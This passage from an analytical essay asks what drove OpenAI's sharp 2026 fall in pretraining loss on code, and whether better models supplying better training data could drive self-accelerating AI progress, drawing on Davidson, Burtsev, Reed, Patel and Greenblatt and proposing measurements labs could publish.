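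The computation needed for the 2026 decline depends on the lowest loss any model could reach on this code, which nobody knows. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses. The table applies Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents to the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming the method stayed the same and text grew with the square root of computation. The exponents come from ordinary text, so the results are only a rough guide to code.

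| Assumed floor | Share of removable loss that disappeared | Increase in computation | Increase in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 26% | 7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 33% | 13-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 0.6 | 44% | 44-fold | 6.6-fold |

At fivefold growth a year, computation would increase only 4.4 times in 11 months. Adding two postponed years of growth would bring the increase to about 110 times, so a delayed scale-up could account for the whole decline. But if OpenAI scaled up in the ordinary way, it also found several times as much text, or a substitute for it, in under a year.

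The lab could have reached its lower losses with the same text only by making its models far larger. By the formula, a larger model can remove at most 45% of the loss above the floor. With a floor of 0.6, the 2026 decline would almost reach this limit, so it would take an impossibly large model. With a floor of 0.5, it would take a model about 44 times as large.

### Better methods and AI's share in them

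Better training methods would lower the loss for the same amount of computation, on prose as well as code. Anthropic has released some evidence of this. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025. Kaplan says algorithms have improved so fast that this progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities.

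Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Anthropic would need about 18 trillion tokens to train a model with 10^26 operations. If it exceeded the rule by as much as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, it would have used roughly 100 trillion, a third of the effective stock of human text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. In either case, Anthropic has not yet reached the limit of human text, so its loss could keep falling.

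The effects of better methods and more computation are hard to separate even with full information. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In an invented example, a design that uses only part of the model for each token saves 10% in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A lab that adopts such a method while scaling up gets a gain that neither change would have given alone.

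AI systems that help with research would lower the loss by finding better methods or data sooner. If they were the main cause, the decline should keep getting steeper as the systems improve, at every lab that uses them heavily. According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computation, and only part of it to automation. OpenAI's pretraining staff said that people came up with all the ideas the staff considered important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent, and credited it with important insights. By then, loss had already been falling quickly for months, so ideas from AI are very unlikely to have started the acceleration, though AI help with coding and experiments may have contributed earlier.

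Evidence from Anthropic concerns capabilities rather than loss. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests instead that Anthropic may just have been later to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

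### More or better data

New data should help most with text that resembles it. If OpenAI had added a lot of code, some of it perhaps written by models, loss on code would fall faster than loss on novels or news. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Critics of OpenAI's chart objected that added code might explain its results, since recent models train more on code and the test consists of code.

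Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures loss on code, web text and miscellaneous text for 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. All the test material was newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and Ivanov concluded that the focus on code probably matters little. But the models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and larger models predict every kind of text better, so the losses would correlate even if extra code explained much of the improvement at a single lab.

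Synthetic data could also have helped lower the loss. Kaplan names it, along with experiments and reinforcement learning, as a reason Anthropic still needs a great deal of computation. That confirms that the company uses substantial computation for synthetic data, but not that the data lowered the loss. Also, if OpenAI's models wrote some of the held-out code in this test, later models trained on similar output would predict that code more easily without having become better at predicting code written by people.

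### A fault in the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Random error from a small test set should raise the measured loss of some models and lower that of others, but loss fell with every release in 2026. A small set could still consistently favor recent models, for example if it is mostly the kind of code they train on.

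OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 with the old one. An uncorrected change could therefore have made the flat stretch look flatter by hiding progress in 2024. But a tokenizer change would appear as a single step, and the 2026 decline is spread over five releases. OpenAI would also have had to split the same code into about 17% more tokens to produce that decline without better prediction.

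METR also noticed that two indexes combining many capability tests show no acceleration to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of December 5, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest a possible explanation. Models may also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and OpenAI's progress may have shifted between this skill and prediction. There is some independent evidence that the lower losses are real. Pachocki says OpenAI's results on unsolved mathematics problems began to arrive in quick succession after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

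### The flat years before 2026

OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.020 in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Running out of good text would produce such a flat stretch, but so would gw's failed scale-up or a decision to work on reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI and Anthropic were both making their models much more capable without improving prediction. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The three Sonnets with equal loss rose from 130 to 140 on the same index.

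GPT-4.5 is evidence that a shortage of text is not the main obstacle to lower loss. This larger model reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, lower than GPT-5's loss six months later. OpenAI could therefore have had lower loss in 2025 but chose models with higher loss, presumably because they were cheaper to run. The evidence is not conclusive, because a larger model can lower the loss for a while even with the same training text.

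### Which views the records weaken

The loss records count most against the claim that usable data had already peaked or run out by the start of 2025. OpenAI's largest improvement in years came in 2026, which would be unexpected if that claim were true, unless new methods or synthetic data had made up for the missing text. In that case, the shortage mattered less than people feared. The records are only weak evidence against Villalobos and colleagues' forecast, which has a median date of 2028.

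Loss would have fallen whether better models supplied more training data or better methods extracted more from the old data. The labs don't publish how much human text and how much synthetic text they used to train each model, so outsiders can't tell from the loss records how much each contributed. Loss on code is also a poor guide to subjects where new human writing may be scarcest, such as local news or specialist medicine.

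### What the labs could disclose

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. That plot would show how much of the 2026 decline came from larger runs. To isolate the effect of data, OpenAI would also have to report, for each base model, how many unique tokens of human text it used, how often it repeated them, and how many synthetic tokens it added.

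Even these totals would not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data, because OpenAI probably changed both at once. OpenAI could separate them by training one model with GPT-5.2's recipe on GPT-6.2 Astra's data and another with Astra's recipe on GPT-5.2's data, using equal computation, as Patel and Han did with small public models. A third run could replace the synthetic part of Astra's data with further passes over its human text. If that replacement raised the loss, the synthetic text had added something that repetition could not. OpenAI should do this at several sizes, because Davidson's scale-dependent methods would look weak in small runs.

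The labs should measure these models on recent human prose as well as code, and report the loss in bits per byte so that differences between tokenizers don't affect the comparison. Kaplan plans to share data on capabilities with OpenAI and others. If both labs tested their models on the same texts, they could at least check whether OpenAI's sharp bend in 2026 also appears on text that neither company wrote.

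## Whether the loop between capability and data speeds up

A rapid fall in the loss of a lab's models does not by itself show that better models caused it by supplying better data. Better models may also yield more data without starting a self-reinforcing process. Whether they start one depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces in the next generation of models.

### A simple model

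As an illustration, suppose that one unit of improvement in a model leads, through better training data, to g units of improvement in the next generation. Those g units then lead to g × g units in the generation after that, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| g | Gains in the next three generations | Total over ten generations | Eventual total |
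|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 | 15.9 | No limit |

Suppose that developers also add one unit to every generation by other means, such as more computation. If g is 0.5, the improvement per generation rises from one unit and levels off at two, whereas if g is 1.1, it keeps growing. A loop with g below 1 therefore makes progress faster but doesn't keep accelerating it.

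Nobody has measured g, and it may differ by channel. It is probably close to zero for transcribing clear speech, since older models already recover most of the words. It may be much higher for checked tasks, where a better model solves problems that the last one never did. The returns from these channels add to each other and to the returns from AI's help with other research. If AI's work on training methods returned 0.85 units and better data returned 0.2, the total of 1.05 would exceed the threshold, though neither would exceed it alone.

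Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold for AI research as a whole. Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number", which plays the role of g, is

R = χ × a / σ

Here, *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and development, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. In this model, extra computing power or staff speeds up research without changing R, so rapid progress is weak evidence that the loop has passed the threshold. Progress may also look ordinary when the loop has only just passed it.

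Gains can also spread between developers. If each of two labs gets back 0.7 units from its own improvement and 0.4 from the other's, the total is 1.1, which puts the pair above the threshold. Data may spread especially easily. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that competitors can collect training data from a model's public interface but can't copy its developer's training tricks that way. He thinks this is why open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months.

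### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) gives the fullest argument that data will slow such a loop but not stop it from accelerating. The paper is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up while computing hardware stays roughly constant. Davidson dates the explosion's start to when a company would make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers, and expects two data problems after that.

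The human-quality ceiling is the quality of the best data that developers can easily draw from human experts and the things they have made. Filtering web pages, paying bankers to demonstrate their work and building environments from existing software all raise data quality toward this ceiling. To go beyond it, models would have to think at length to produce better demonstrations than any they had seen, and developers would train the next model on the results. Davidson thinks this is possible, but harder than copying experts.

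The other problem, which Davidson calls the paradigm tax, is that little has been written about a newly invented technique. Models understand the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If AI invents a successor, no such body of writing will exist. A handful of AI-written papers would not be enough, because models need many varied examples to learn a concept well. AI could therefore match people on existing techniques but do worse than them on techniques it had invented.

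When a new technique has few training examples, developers can have models write a large and varied set, or find methods that learn more from a few. Both take computation and research time. Developers would adopt a new technique only if it justified that computation and time, but avoiding promising techniques would slow progress too.

Davidson's central claim is that both problems stay equally severe from one step to the next. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months. Progress is slower, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

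Davidson also considers that data might get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling. Past progress would then already include a small extra slowdown each year that would end once data passed the ceiling, so progress would accelerate more than past trends imply. Davidson thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely, because extracting data and constructing it are different activities. In many fields data is already close to the ceiling, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the jump may be small.

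### If the handicap grows

The argument fails if data problems get worse fast enough. The table extends Davidson's example by a third step, which would take a quarter of a month without data problems. In the rows with data problems, the first step takes 1.5 times as long, and the rows differ in how that multiple changes from step to step.

| Multiple by which data lengthens each step | First step, months | Second step | Third step |
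|---|---|---|---|
| No data problems | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Stays at 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Doubles each time | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Quadruples each time | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Grows sixfold each time | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |

Acceleration stops when the multiple grows as fast as the steps would otherwise shorten. The fourfold increase per step follows from Davidson's figures of four months and one month, which are only illustrative, and a much smaller increase could be enough. If each step would otherwise take 20% less time than the last, a multiple that grew by 25% per step would cancel the acceleration.

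Burtsev models this kind of handicap, with σ rising and R falling as research nears the limit of what current methods can achieve. In one example, σ equals 2/(1 − x), where x is the share of the distance to the limit already covered. If the gain that survives development, χ × a, stayed at 6, R would be 3 at the start, 1.5 halfway and below 1 after two-thirds of the distance. Even strong acceleration could therefore end, though a major new method might move the limit and restart it.

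The handicap might grow. Each rise in quality above the human ceiling may take more thinking than the one before, and human experts would be less able to catch mistakes. Techniques also build on one another, so a model might have to learn a new one that relies on others hardly anyone has written about. But the handicap could shrink. Once models can learn a technique from a few papers, the paradigm tax disappears, and Davidson expects AI researchers to work on making this possible. Equal handicaps are a reasonable starting assumption, but there is little evidence for them.

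### Whether research judgement needs efficient learning

A reader's reply on Forethought's newsletter suggests that the loop may not speed up at all until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Researchers need judgement about which experiments to run, and they have to update that judgement from a few recent results as the field changes. An AI that needs thousands of examples to do this would always be behind.

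Patel raises the same question and argues that larger models won't close the gap with people, because even an infinitely large model would reduce the text needed only about tenfold, and people's advantage is far larger.

Davidson answers that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data. Without people, AI would manage through constant testing and very long reasoning, and make up the lost time elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher, gives a different answer in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate with Patel from August 2026. Greenblatt considers machine learning shallow compared with mathematics, with mostly modest advances that can be added together, so a model could acquire judgement by practicing on thousands of small training runs that a program can score. Greenblatt expects AI to be weakest at decisions about very large experiments, because a lab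 gets only a few attempts at those. Training smaller models more often would give AI more practice but reduce performance somewhat.

There is a little evidence that models' research judgement can improve without human-level data efficiency, at least about techniques that people have already described. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The comparison can't show how well a model would judge techniques it had invented itself.

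Davidson concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. The length of the delay would depend on how well skills from reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks and, if they carry over badly, on how hard it is to gather data about AI research. Such a delay would affect when the loop starts more than whether it speeds up afterwards.

### Who makes the new data

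The loop is stronger if models can build training environments themselves than if human experts have to. Greenblatt believes that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build and use large amounts of AI labor to build it. Greenblatt also thinks AI's research ability would not be hugely different without the last two doublings of expert data, and points out that labs spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computation as on data. Patel replies that oil is only about 1.5% of economic output, yet the economy would stop without it. Patel is right that an input can be important even if it accounts for a small share of spending, but this doesn't show that expert data is essential.

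People who build environments report a shortage of experts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. The work depends on a small number of specialists in such attacks, and McIntyre warns that companies that expand too quickly will "just produce slop". If that holds in most fields, a better model adds little to the supply of environments, because revenue from the model can pay for experts but doesn't increase their number. McIntyre thinks this could change.

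### Data that takes time to collect

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, objects more broadly that for most jobs, the web contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better data efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist, and some of it can't exist yet, because nobody knows how customers will respond to a product until they can buy it. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue similarly expects data collection to determine how fast AI automates the economy, and predicts that spending on outside data suppliers will grow from about $7 billion a year to more than $100 billion by 2030.

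Davidson thinks a thousand people per job could record enough experience in four months. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the initial attempt to learn from the first months of recordings would fail. In Reed's view, developers would then have to find out how to use such data, and the delays would add up to several years. Davidson's estimate covers only the recording, so the two disagree mostly about how many rounds of recording and retraining a job would take.

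In Burtsev's model, a small extra improvement can't grow faster than ln R divided by the length of a development cycle, however fast the research is. With R at 1.1, which is above the threshold, the improvement takes at least 7.3 cycles to double. That is 3.6 years if a cycle lasts six months, and 14.5 years if collecting data lengthens it to two years.

This objection applies less to AI research, since labs can observe their own work and test ideas immediately. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. Progress in programming and AI research could therefore speed up, as Davidson expects, while progress in running companies or negotiating treaties is delayed by a lack of data, as Reed expects.

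Davidson replies that an efficient learning method, once found, would work almost anywhere. The same learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. Reed doubts that researchers could recognize the best learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Davidson would test candidates on digital tasks as different as video games, accounting software and government computer systems, plus a few real jobs. That seems a fair test for office work but a weaker one for work that depends on how people react.

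Reed also expects checks to mislead a lab working in isolation. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. In Burtsev's formula, bad checks lower χ, the share of a gain that survives. If R were 1.1 with perfect checks, losing a tenth of each gain would lower it to 0.99, just below the threshold. Greenblatt thinks AI research is unusually easy to check, because a lab trying to halve the cost of a training run can see when it is halfway there. But a cheaper run doesn't show that the resulting model has better judgement.

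### Forecasting models that include data

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts data collection at the start of the loop, because flaws in the data limit every later stage. Forecasting models have only begun to include it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models raise revenue, revenue pays for more data, and data improves the models. The loop's strength is the product of how strongly each step responds to the one before. For example, if 1% more capability raised revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more data raised capability by 0.2%, the loop would contribute 0.1 to a total that has to exceed 1.

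They left this part out of their rough calibration, mainly for simplicity and because they expect loops through the economy to be slower. Estimates of labs' data spending are also scarce. The calibration covers only the loop through AI's help with research, and measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. After a rise of about 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. On that estimate, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength needed. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point also seems to be rising.

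This kind of model supports part of Davidson's reasoning. A fixed handicap multiplies the speed of progress by a constant and leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold moves only if extra research effort brings proportionally less improvement. In Patel and Han's small training runs, better data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain, measured in doublings of efficiency. With that share, if each doubling of research effort brought half as much progress in data as before, the threshold would rise from 15% to 23%.

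Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate how much software efficiency rises when research effort doubles. Their estimates fall on both sides of the level needed for acceleration. Allowing for limited computing power cuts every estimate to a third, below that level. They also say that acceleration would look less likely if most past progress came from better data. Patel and Han's results suggest that it did, but Greenblatt thinks the kind of data matters. AI could research better ways to filter web pages with a modest number of chips, unlike collecting more work from experts.

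In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved toward expecting acceleration after METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Davidson now thinks that better models add much more research labor than expected, and that extra research effort improves models somewhat more than expected. Davidson is still unsure how much limited computing power will hold research back, and concludes that "it could still go either way". The update does not separate data from other inputs to research.

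### How to measure the loop

A lab could estimate g directly by comparing two of its successive models. Each would prepare training data for a new student model, with the same computing budget, source material and human help. If the newer model scored ten points higher than the older one, and its student scored three points higher than the older model's student, g would be about 0.3 for that kind of data. Separate tests for filtering, rewriting and building environments would show which channels matter. Repeating the tests over several generations of models would show whether g was rising or falling.

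Researchers could test Davidson's assumption of equal handicaps by recording how much computation and expert time each further gain takes in fields where models already outperform the best people. If these requirements jumped once and then leveled off, the assumption would look sound. If they kept rising, researchers could compare their growth with the speed-up from better models.

Researchers could measure the paradigm tax with a programming language or training method invented after a model's training data ends. They would give the model 10, 1,000 or 100,000 AI-written examples, then have it do research with the new tool. If each generation of models needed fewer examples to work as well with the new tool as with familiar ones, the tax would be shrinking.

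Greenblatt proposes a test of how much human experts matter. One team would take a pretrained model and train it further with the best current methods and almost no expert data. Another would use 2024 methods and a great deal of expert data. A third would combine the current methods with a great deal of expert data, which would show how much experts still add. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish their spending on data and the share of technical advances that come from AI. Labs could also report how long it took to collect each new kind of real-world data and use it to improve a model. If those delays stayed at a year or more while models improved, Reed's objection would hold for work outside the lab even if AI research was accelerating.
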